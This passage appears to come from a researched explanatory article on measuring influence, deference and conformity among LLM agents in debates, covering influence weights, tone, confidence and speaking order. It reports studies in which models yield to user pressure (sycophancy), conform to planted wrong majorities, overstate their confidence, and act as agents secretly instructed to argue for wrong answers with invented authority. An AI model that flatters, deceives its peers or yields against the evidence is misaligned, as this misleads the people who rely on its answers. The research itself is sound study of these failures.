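*b* = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (*a* + *b*)/2.

The second equation gives *b* = 0.45*a*/0.55, or about 0.82*a*. Putting this into the first gives *a* ≈ 0.96 and *b* ≈ 0.78. The group's average belief is (0.96 + 0.78 + 0.78)/3 ≈ 0.84. Only A started above 0, so all of that average comes from A. A therefore holds about 84 percent of the influence, although it was outnumbered two to one, and B and C hold about 8 percent each. If all three were equally stubborn, each would hold a third.

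The beliefs along the way are also informative:

| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Equilibrium | 0.96 | 0.78 |

B and C favour A's answer from the second round on, so an observer who arrived then would see three agents in agreement and no sign of a leader. A has influence because it keeps its answer while B and C keep taking the other agents' answers into account. The calculation is the same whether A is right or wrong.

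With real agents, researchers know the beliefs but have to estimate the weights. Bause and colleagues had five agents debate for five rounds, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models, and looked for the weights that best reproduced the recorded beliefs. The typical error was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in these fits confident agents tended to have more influence. The close fit is limited evidence for the equation, because the full version has 25 adjustable numbers for five agents and the weights varied from question to question. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) used a more demanding test, estimating the weights from early rounds and using them to predict later ones, and reports that they predicted much, but not all, of what happened.

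In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) got much worse results when they predicted entirely new runs. Three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms, and each agent saw one neighbour's answer. The Friedkin-Johnsen model explained on average only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in how beliefs changed between rounds, depending on the language model. One reason is that an agent's belief in the right answer sometimes rose above every agent's starting belief, which the model's weighted averaging cannot produce. Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden "anchor", a belief toward which each agent drifts regardless of what its neighbours say. This raised the share of variation explained from 4 to 44 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but it did not help for Qwen3-32B and made predictions far worse for gpt-oss-20b.

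*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also describes biases that do not depend on the starting opinions, and adds a term for them to the equation. Without this term, if three copies of a model all drift toward the same answer, the copy that started closest to it may be mistaken for the leader. Fit also varied by model family in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), where agents based on DeepSeek V3 followed the classical equations closely and those based on Mistral Large followed them least closely.

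Researchers can check the estimation method by building agents whose stubbornness they already know. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) did this with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and recovered the chosen settings from the agents' conversations. So the method can work when agents update in roughly the way it assumes. For ordinary agents, an influence weight is trustworthy only if it also predicts runs that the researcher left out of the fit.

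### Rare disagreements, shared answers and busy talkers

Strong agents may disagree too rarely to measure their deference rate reliably. Suppose two copies of a model disagree on five of 100 questions and one copy gives way on three of them. Its deference rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The five questions are also likely to be the hardest, where giving way is most reasonable.

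In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models under pressure from a user gave way in 3.5 percent of conversations about puzzles they reliably solved alone and 35.5 percent of those about puzzles they could not solve. A single overall rate can hide this difference, so experimenters should first ask each question several times without any peers, then report results for easy and hard questions separately. Scripted peers, like those in Qu and colleagues' study, can disagree on any question, but they never change their answers, so an experiment that uses them can measure deference in only one direction.

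When two agents agree, both may simply have found the right answer. Saving the answers from before the conversation removes much of this problem, but agents may also reach the same answer later by separate routes. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. They then estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

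*n*ₑff = 3/(1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness. Three agents whose errors are independent count as three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions that had divided the copies at the start, they were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone. Communication therefore removed most of their remaining independence. This figure does not identify a leader, since copying one agent and converging on a compromise can both produce it.

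Every log contains message counts, but they don't show whose view changed anybody's work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), 84 percent of messages in one set of teams went from workers to the lead agent, mostly as reports on their work. Measuring leadership by messages sent would therefore identify the workers as leaders, while measuring it by messages received would identify the lead agent.

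*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) found that how much leaders wrote depended on whether the other agents knew about them. Visible leaders wrote on average 195 words more than their workers, while hidden orchestrators wrote 162 fewer. Messages alone can also miss some influence, as *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that many changes of belief were not visible in what the agents wrote. A record of who could read which message can help rule out influence but not prove it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore keeps one map of the messages agents were exposed to and another of those that influenced them.

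### Measures for a quiz, a debate and a workspace

For a quiz with known answers, harmful and beneficial revision rates are the best measures, provided the experiment includes a second request without peers and a version without a speaker. For tasks with no correct answer, the deference rate and the conformity shift still work. Competence cannot explain who prevails in such tasks, so *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) uses one to compare the influence of different models in a mixed population.

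Measuring influence in a debate requires a private record of every agent's beliefs after each round. Influence weights can then summarise the whole conversation, but intervening directly on a message gives better evidence of its effect. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) does this with a *message rerun*, which keeps the task and the earlier conversation the same and measures how one message changes the probabilities the receiving agent gives to each answer. This requires access to those probabilities, or many repeated runs to estimate them.

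*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) instead measures how far an agent's neighbours move in the same direction in the round after the agent moves, and subtracts the alignment expected by chance. This can detect an agent whose changes of mind spread, but it works badly for stubborn leaders. In the worked example, A briefly moves down from 1 to 0.8 while B and C keep moving up, so A would get a negative score before the correction for chance, despite having 84 percent of the influence.

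A workspace log rarely contains the same question asked twice, so the natural unit to measure is an instruction. An analyst can record who gave it, whether the recipient opened it, and whether the recipient then followed it. In the groundwater run, Wang and colleagues counted 56 instructions to named teammates, of which agent_2 wrote 31. Other agents also named agent_2 most often, in 302 posts, compared with 248 for agent_4. Agent_4 had made the team's breakthrough, so mentions probably reflected interest in its results as well as authority. Instructions are better evidence than mentions of who was leading, and compliance with them is better still, especially if the analyst also checks how often agents take similar steps without being told.

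If researchers can rerun a team without one of its agents, they can measure how much the result depends on that agent. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of GPT-5.4 agents. Removing one agent at a time identified the key agents about as well as testing many combinations, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost. Asking a language model to predict what would happen without an agent was cheaper but unreliable. On a planning task set in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success for teams that failed.

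But a team can depend on an agent without deferring to it. The team may fail without the only agent that can run a certain tool, even if nobody follows that agent's advice, and removing an orchestrator may stop the program from working. Finding the agent responsible for a failed run is a separate problem with its own tracing methods. To test deference in a workspace, the closest equivalent of swapping a cue is to restore the files and messages to the moment before an instruction, put another agent's name on the same text, and run the team several times from there.

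## Testing the effect of confidence, length and style

To test whether a confident tone is more persuasive, an experimenter needs messages that give the same answer and reasons and differ only in how confident they sound. The simplest way to make them is to swap single words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used words such as "might" and "seems" for a hedged tone, "likely" for a neutral tone and "definitely" for a confident tone, and checked that the edits did not change other features, such as length. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) allows finer differences in confidence. It lists hedging phrases with how much confidence a group of language models thought each expressed, and has a model rewrite a sentence to match the chosen phrases while preserving its meaning.

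In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole documents. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference, once in a confident tone and once in a hesitant one, telling it to keep the claims, evidence, structure and length. They then counted *hedges*, which weaken a commitment ("appears"), and *boosters*, which strengthen it ("clearly"). The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters per thousand words, and the confident versions had 0.8 and 3.2. An automatic test of factual consistency with the original scored the confident versions 0.965 out of 1 and the hesitant ones 0.895. The hesitant versions' score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedges and boosters, so the hedges explain part of the gap, but some content may have changed too.

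Language models then reviewed the papers, seeing one version at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the sure version higher for 40 percent of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6 percent. The corresponding figures were 20 and 8 percent for GPT-5.5, and 36 and 27 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average difference was at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but many papers were near the acceptance threshold, so a small difference could change the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the sure version of 21 percent of the papers, and only the hesitant version of 2.8 percent.

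Hedging seems to lower scores more than emphasis raises them. Adding hedges to the sure versions lowered the scores from all three models, while removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Claude. But the hesitant rewrites had nine times as many hedges as the original papers, and the sure ones had less than twice as many boosters, so the experiment changed hedging much more than emphasis. In an older test, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), model judges favored neutral answers over both hedged and emphatic ones, and more capable judges were less affected. A neutral version is worth including because without one we can't tell whether a gap in scores comes from the sure wording or the hesitant wording.

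### How sure the receiving agent already is

Unlike a reviewer, an agent in a discussion usually has its own answer to defend. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied how a model's confidence in its answer affects whether it switches. Their *self-confidence* is the probability that a model gives to its own answer on a multiple-choice question before it hears from a peer. Their *perceived confidence* is the probability that the same model gave, also before hearing from the peer, to the answer the peer will put forward. Despite its name, it does not measure the peer's tone. Cho and colleagues set it by choosing the peer's answer to be the model's own first choice, its second choice, a random draw or the option it thought least likely.

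GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, switched its answer in 48 percent of cases when the peer gave the model's second choice, 33 percent when the peer's answer was drawn at random and 29 percent when it was the option the model considered least likely. It switched in only 3 percent of cases when the peer agreed with it. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, switching in 45 percent of cases for the second choice and 29 percent for the least likely option. Switching was most common when a model had low confidence in its own answer and perceived the peer as highly confident.

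Those two conditions are nearly the same. The model's own answer is by definition the one it thinks most probable, and the probabilities add up to 100 percent, so the peer's answer can never have more than 50 percent. A model that gives 45 percent to its own answer and 40 percent to the peer's is almost undecided, so a small influence will change its answer. A model that gives its own answer 90 percent has at most 10 percent left for the peer's. The result fits sensible updating well, but it can't show whether sounding sure makes a peer more persuasive.

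The choice of questions strongly affected how often the model switched answers. When the peer gave the model's second choice, GPT-4o mini switched to it on 51 percent of questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam on which it scored 45 percent alone, but on only 9 percent from ARC-Challenge, where it scored 93 percent. An experimenter who uses different questions for the confident and hesitant messages could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of tone. Instructions mattered much less. The switching rate on MMLU-Pro stayed at 55 percent whether agents were told to be agreeable or stubborn.

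Measuring self-confidence can also change it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models with lower initial confidence gave in to persuasion sooner. It also found that asking for a confidence score changed how well models held to their answers, by amounts that varied widely between models. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoided one such problem by obtaining confidence estimates from models that had no memory of their first judgement. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were biased toward their earlier choices, yet gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice. Measuring an agent's confidence in a separate run and leaving the number out of the conversation is therefore safer.

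### One deciding agent and five peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment on how messages sway an agent. One agent read short answers from five peers, each with a reason, and then gave the final answer. Ko and colleagues secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong option, while the others tried to answer correctly. In the first part, all six agents ran on the same model, and the peers' messages appeared in random order.

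The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy, in percent, on 600 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10 percent.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 38.2 | 40.0 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| 1 | 35.5 | 42.8 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 57.7 |
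| 2 | 32.5 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 26.5 | 20.3 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 22.6 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 15.2 |

One or two wrong peers had little effect on accuracy. A third gave the wrong answer a majority, and accuracy dropped sharply, by 18 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 14 for Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o lost more when a fourth peer was wrong. Its larger drop also came with the fourth wrong peer on a set of questions about gender stereotypes, where the text doesn't settle the matter and the right answer is "unknown". It scored 96.3 percent on these with two wrong peers, 82.7 with three and 38.3 with four. Some models held up fairly well until only one peer still gave the right answer.

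Wrong peers also misled OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ko and colleagues put it in the deciding role, with GPT-4o as the misleading peers. On similar questions about race, its accuracy fell from 98.6 percent with two wrong peers to 66.8 percent with three and 27.8 percent with five. When the text did contain the answer, it still scored 71.7 percent with five wrong peers.

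Two features of the design make it hard to attribute these figures to conformity alone. Each added opponent replaced a peer that was trying to help, so the right side shrank whenever the wrong side grew. The prompts also told the deciding agent to base its answer on the peers' responses, and some told it to combine them into one conclusion, so an agent that followed the majority was partly following instructions.

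### Longer messages, rhetoric and larger opponents

The human finding on speaking time suggests that a longer message should have more influence. Ko and colleagues tested this with a single opponent, running both sides on the 7B or 14B version of Qwen2.5. The opponent's argument ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs, or roughly 50 to 250 words for the 14B model.

The effect depended heavily on the task. As the argument got longer, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 81.4 to 71.9 percent on gender questions that the text answers, and from 91.4 to 81.2 percent on the matching race questions. Its accuracy barely changed on questions where the correct answer was "unknown". On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points for the 14B model and by 1 to 2.7 points for the 7B model, depending on the subject.

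Ko and colleagues suggest that one wordy opponent can lower a model's score as much as a larger group can. This roughly held for the 7B model on the questions with an answer in the text, where a three-paragraph argument lowered its score by 3 points and a second opponent lowered it by about the same amount. For the 14B model, the long argument lowered the score a little over half as much as a second opponent did.

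They also told three opponents to argue in one of Aristotle's three styles. An appeal to credibility stressed the speaker's experience and authority, an appeal to logic gave data and references, and an appeal to emotion used vivid language. None of the styles made the opponents more effective against the 7B model. Against the 14B model, credibility and logic lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject, and all three styles lowered it on the questions where "unknown" was right, by up to 7 points. The styles had no effect on questions where the text gave the answer.

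The comparison probably understates the effect of rhetoric, because the opponents in the "neutral" condition were already told to be persuasive. Their prompts also allowed invented authority, and one version asked for an argument that sounded "confident, logical, and impossible to doubt". No opponent was hesitant, so the experiment also can't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

The last comparison changed the model used for three opponents. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy in percent. BBQ is the set of stereotype questions, here averaged over gender and race.

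| Model of the three opponents | Decider Qwen2.5 7B, BBQ | Decider Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | Decider Qwen2.5 14B, BBQ | Decider Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 29.9 | 78.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 22.6 | 69.4 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.9 | 25.4 | 74.1 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 25.2 | 72.4 | 35.1 |

Within each family, the larger model misled the decider more, though the gap between the two GPT models on MMLU-Pro is tiny. Qwen2.5 14B misled it more than GPT-4o did in three of the four columns. Ko and colleagues think that a shared family style makes an argument more convincing. The messages identified agents only by labels such as "agent 3", so the decider must have responded to something in the text rather than to a model's name. The text may simply have made a better argument for the wrong answer.

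### Separating tone from argument

A longer message may be more persuasive because it has room for more reasons or because it repeats its answer more often. Hu and Qu found that repeating one wrong answer could move models more than adding new speakers who gave it, so repetition alone can persuade. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing a message that gives one reason in 50 words, one that restates the same reason over 250 words, and one that gives five different reasons in 250 words. If restating the reason persuades no better than giving it once, the extra influence of long messages comes from the reasons in them.

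The wording of an objection can strongly affect how often a model gives way, even when the objection contains no reasons. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested several ways for a user to object to a model's answer and averaged the results over eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. The models adopted the user's answer in 84.5 percent of cases after a flat statement that the answer should be C, and in 53.8 percent after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." They adopted it in 56.1 percent of cases when the user gave a complete line of reasoning, and in 24.1 percent when the user only presented C as an answer to assess alongside the model's earlier analysis.

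The messages with the highest and lowest of these rates gave the same answer and no argument, so wording alone made a difference of 60 points. It is less clear that confidence caused it, because the flat statement came from a user and can be read as an instruction, while the lowest-scoring message explicitly asked for a fresh assessment. More confident wording also isn't always more persuasive. In Hu and Qu's comparison, the named peers that had more influence than "Person 1" sounded more hesitant, with lines like "I'm fairly sure it's B", although their names and conversational style may have contributed.

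Better arguments also help persuade models. Kim and Khashabi had another model grade both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale. When models gave way, the user's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than their own on average. When they held firm, their own scored 2.6 points higher on average.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, came closer to changing the content while keeping the style. They used court cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed, and had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides before a model judge. One copy received a summary of the arguments made in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but usually by a small margin, with win rates between 51 and 68 percent. Content therefore had some effect of its own. The number of arguments alone doesn't seem to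 determine how persuasive a model is, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments per submission but GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates ranked it last, so the model judges may also have been reacting to features that lawyers don't count as strengths.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

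Giving weight to a confident peer makes sense if the peer is well *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 90 percent of the time when it says it is 90 percent sure. Models in debates usually aren't. Prasad (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, which privately rated their chance of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should average 50 percent, but they averaged 72.9 percent at the start and 83 percent by the last round. In 61.7 percent of debates, both sides put their chances above 75 percent.

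Agents are overconfident even when they are only trying to find the right answer rather than win a debate, where they might have a reason to exaggerate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence rose during group discussions by 10.5 points when the group ended up wrong and 5.5 points when it ended up right. The groups that were wrong finished with nearly 90 percent confidence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes an extreme case in which debating copies of Ministral, a small open model, reported 98.1 percent confidence on hard arithmetic problems and were right 14.4 percent of the time.

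Overconfidence would matter less if the right agents were surer than the wrong ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the confidence of right and wrong copies of Qwen differed by only 1.6 points out of 100, and in more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams every agent reported the same confidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.10 between confidence after debate and being right. Answers given with 60 to 70 percent confidence were right 62.9 percent of the time, and those given with 90 percent or more were right about 58 percent of the time. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 61 percent of the time after debate, compared with 54 percent before. Debate therefore made confidence slightly more informative in that study and less informative in *The Cost of Consensus*, but it would be unwise to let the surest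 agent decide in either case.

Agents still seem to respond to these numbers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), which paired Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent reported higher confidence. The experiment can't show whether the score itself persuaded the model or whether confident opponents argued better. In 577 cases, though, debate corrected a first speaker that had been wrong with more than 90 percent confidence.

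Rescaling each agent's confidence scores to fit its past accuracy helps only partly. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tried this with GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi, but GPT-4o mini could still report much lower confidence than Phi when GPT-4o mini was right and Phi was wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that agents may ignore or misuse even good scores. It therefore trains agents to state confidence that matches their accuracy and to weigh their peers' confidence properly.

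### A test with four results

A reader can check how a particular agent responds to tone with a few hundred questions that have known answers:

1. Ask the agent each question several times alone. Keep 200 that it reliably gets right and 200 that it reliably gets wrong.
2. Write one message from a peer for each question, with an answer and a single reason. The message should give a wrong answer where the agent was right, and the right answer where it was wrong.
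3. Make a hesitant and a sure version of every message. "I might be wrong, but I think the answer is B" and "There is no doubt at all that the answer is B" have the same number of words. Leave the reason untouched, because "the data seem to rule out A" is a weaker reason than "the data rule out A".
4. Show each version in a fresh conversation, in the place where peers' messages normally arrive, and ask again. Add a run that only asks the agent to reconsider.

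This gives a harmful and a beneficial revision rate for each tone. Kim and Khashabi's two short objections can serve as an example, although their wording differed in more than sureness:

| | Hesitant | Sure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right, message was wrong | 42.5% | 75.7% | 33.2 points |
| Model was wrong, message was right | 64.5% | 92.9% | 28.4 points |

Both rates rose by similar amounts, so the sure wording made the models follow the message far more often without making them better at choosing when to follow it. If equal numbers of starting answers were right and wrong, the hesitant message would raise accuracy by (64.5 − 42.5)/2 = 11 points and the sure one by 8.6.

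If only the beneficial rate rises, the agent probably checks the reason and gives weight to a confident tone when the reason is sound. If only the harmful rate rises, a confident tone is dangerous for this agent, unless the beneficial rate was already too high to rise further. If neither rate changes, tone may not matter, or the two versions may have been too alike. A separate model can check how alike they were by rating how confident each one sounds. With 200 questions per group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance, though comparing the two versions question by question usually narrows that margin.

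A rise in both rates doesn't prove that the agent is gullible, since it may reasonably assume that confident peers tend to be right. Researchers can test this by showing the agent ten earlier answers from the same peer, already graded, in which the confident answers were wrong as often as the hesitant ones. An agent that updates sensibly should then give the peer's tone much less weight.

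## Testing the effect of speaking order

People who speak first often have more influence on a discussion, and a designer might expect the same of agents. An agent that goes first both commits to an answer before reading any others and has its message placed earlier in the text that the next agent reads. Rearranging finished answers in a prompt changes only their positions, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out. Changing the speaking order also changes what the later agents write, because they read the earlier messages first.

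Speaking first is an advantage if later speakers adapt their answers to what they have read, but speaking last can also be an advantage, because the last message is the most recent when the next agent starts to write. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, saw the advantage shift from the first speaker to the second. When the second of two models could see the first one's answer before giving its own, it generally adopted that answer, even if it would have answered differently alone. They therefore had both models answer alone before the discussion, and the second model then had the advantage.

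Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired a strong model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 trivia questions. After discussion, the pair answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly when the weak model went first and about 69 percent when the strong one did. Each model gave its opening answer without seeing the other's, but the one that went first was also the first to read a conflicting answer and reply to it. The discussion stopped as soon as the two agreed, so if the first model accepted the second's answer, the second never had to reconsider. The researchers then trained the strong model on dialogues, rewarding it both for resisting wrong answers and for accepting right ones. This persuasion-balanced training reduced the gap between the two orders from about six percentage points to two.

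### How early speakers gain weight by simple averaging

Early speakers can gain influence even if nobody is biased toward them. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, modelled a group that has to agree on a number. The members regard each other as equally reliable and speak in a fixed order. After every speech, each listener moves to the midpoint between its own current estimate and the speaker's. The table shows how three members' estimates change over one round when only the first speaker starts with a high estimate.

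| | First speaker | Second speaker | Third speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first speech | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After the second speech | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| After the third speech | 62.5 | 50 | 50 |
| After many rounds | 57 | 57 | 57 |

If the member who starts at 100 speaks last instead, the group settles on 14. If all three exchanged their estimates at once and averaged them, they would settle on 33. In general, each speaker's starting estimate has half the weight of the previous speaker's, so in a group of three the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With five members, the first speaker's estimate has a weight of 16/31, or just over half.

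Only the first speaker announces an opinion that no other speaker has influenced. When the second member speaks, the first speaker's opinion already makes up half of its estimate of 50, so listeners who treat that estimate as a fresh opinion count the first speaker twice. A listener who remembered the first speech and knew the averaging rule could work out that the second speaker had started at 0. The result therefore depends on members who update after every speech, announce only their current estimate, and don't correct for what earlier speakers contributed to it. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call such members boundedly rational. They also found no established evidence of this effect in real human groups.

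The simulations dropped the assumption that all members are equally reliable. Some anchoring remained even when the first speaker's reliability was 0.6 and everyone else's was 0.9. A highly reliable member had less of an advantage when speaking in the middle or at the end.

Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2024), in *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation*, compared the effects of speaking order and social influence. Their simulated groups had 3 to 99 members, who ranked three options and moved toward each announced ranking by an amount that depended on the speaker's influence. In groups of three, the final ranking was at least as close to the most influential member's original ranking as to anyone else's in 64 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for the first speaker. In groups of seven, the first speaker was already ahead on this measure.

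Almost all of the advantage went to the first few speakers. In groups of 51, speaking first instead of last brought the final ranking closer to the speaker's own by 21.7 percent of the largest possible distance. The gain was 10.5 percent for speaking second, 4.8 for third and 1.5 for fourth, and later positions made no difference. Speaking first did not help members with almost no influence. When Braun and colleagues had members give their own view at least as much weight as any speaker's, the benefit of speaking first fell to 4.7 percent, so stubborn agents should show a smaller effect than agreeable ones.

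Braun and colleagues doubt that reshuffling the order in each round would help much, because everyone has already moved toward the first speaker by the second round. They consider it unrealistic to expect people to hear everyone out before changing their minds. This is easy to arrange with agents, since the harness can hold back all messages until every agent has answered.

### Why the last message can count for more

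In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing only the order in which finished answers are listed. They used groups of ten copies of one model. Each copy answered a question alone, read all the other answers and then answered again. The researchers listed the answers in a fixed order, shuffled them, put the correct ones first ("truth first") or put them last ("truth last"). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the fixed and shuffled orders, but truth last improved it, in some cases by more than 20 points. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary debate and truth last, in percent, for five of the nine models.

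| Model | Logical deduction | Geometric shapes | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.2 → 64.0 | 25.2 → 48.0 | 69.6 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 76.0 | 74.4 → 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 76.0 → 89.6 | 65.2 → 89.6 | 87.2 → 91.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 → 90.4 | 72.2 → 76.0 | 76.4 → 76.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 94.0 → 94.0 | 65.2 → 69.6 | 79.8 → 80.8 |

Stronger models gained less, partly because they had fewer mistakes left to correct. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen-Plus and the DeepSeek model both started at 65.2 percent on geometric shapes, but Qwen-Plus gained 4.4 points and the DeepSeek model gained 24.4. Qwen-Plus may be less sensitive to position, or its copies may have disagreed less often, leaving fewer chances to move a correct answer to the end.

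Late messages had more influence even when they were wrong. On three questions, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B a list of 40 correct answers and added wrong ones after them. About 20 wrong answers were enough to change the outcome half the time.

A real group can't use truth last, because it requires knowing which answers are correct. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues put the agent whose answer agreed most with the others' at the end. This raised accuracy by at most 9.6 points. Qwen2.5 3B gained only 3.2 points on geometric shapes, compared with 22.8 for truth last. On its own, that model answered only 27 percent of those questions correctly, so its most common answer was probably often wrong. For the DeepSeek model, which gained the most from the substitute, a plain vote among independent answers worked about as well, scoring 86.8 percent on logical deduction and 74.0 on shapes,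 compared with 85.2 and 74.8 for the reordered debate.

### Whether the advantage lasts

In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, the first speaker's advantage never fades, because members have nothing to return to once they have moved. The hidden anchors that Pokharel and Dantu added to their model of debate would change this, because each agent keeps drifting back to its own anchor. In their equation, an agent's belief *x* changes in each round by

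−α(*x* − *y*) − β(*x* − *b*),

where *y* is the neighbour's belief, *b* is the anchor, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. The estimated β averaged between 0.34 and 0.36 in all three language models they tested. On its own, a pull of 0.34 removes about a third of the distance to the anchor in each round and leaves only an eighth after five rounds. If agents behave this way, an opening speech should matter less and less as the debate goes on.

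The anchor was usually close to the agents' opening answers for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, but for Llama-3.1-70B it lay well outside the range of those answers in 92 percent of runs. The anchor need not be right, and the Llama groups were the least accurate, with 43 percent correct diagnoses compared with 57 percent for each of the other two models.

This is weak evidence about speaking order because Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from stated probabilities and did not vary who spoke first. For individual agents in single runs, the confidence interval for β also included zero in 46 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model.

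*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varied the speaking order by having a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible orders. All the agents' early statements leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. This effect faded by the closing remarks, when attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or a neutral agent had opened. The assigned political roles may have anchored the agents' attitudes, so the effect might fade less among agents without such roles.

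Seeing what others have said in the same round may affect how agents debate without changing how much they converge. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three fairly small models forecast how 20 events would affect inflation. Agents saw what others had already said in the same round under one rule, and only the previous round under another. They referred to their peers slightly more often under the first rule, but neither this difference nor the difference in convergence was statistically significant. Speaking order was random under both rules, so no agent always went first, but this also meant that the experiment did not estimate the advantage of going first.

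A third rule made forecasts converge much more. A judge model ranked the agents, tended to let higher-ranked agents speak earlier, and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. Convergence meant a smaller spread among the forecasts, and leaving out one forecast can shrink the spread even if no agent changes its forecast. The ranked order may therefore have contributed little to the result. Zargari Marandi also did not measure the forecasts' accuracy.

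### Agents that take the first offer

Going first helped most in simulated markets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, customer agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of the proposals. They chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some conditions. GPT-4.1, at its most balanced, chose the first 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

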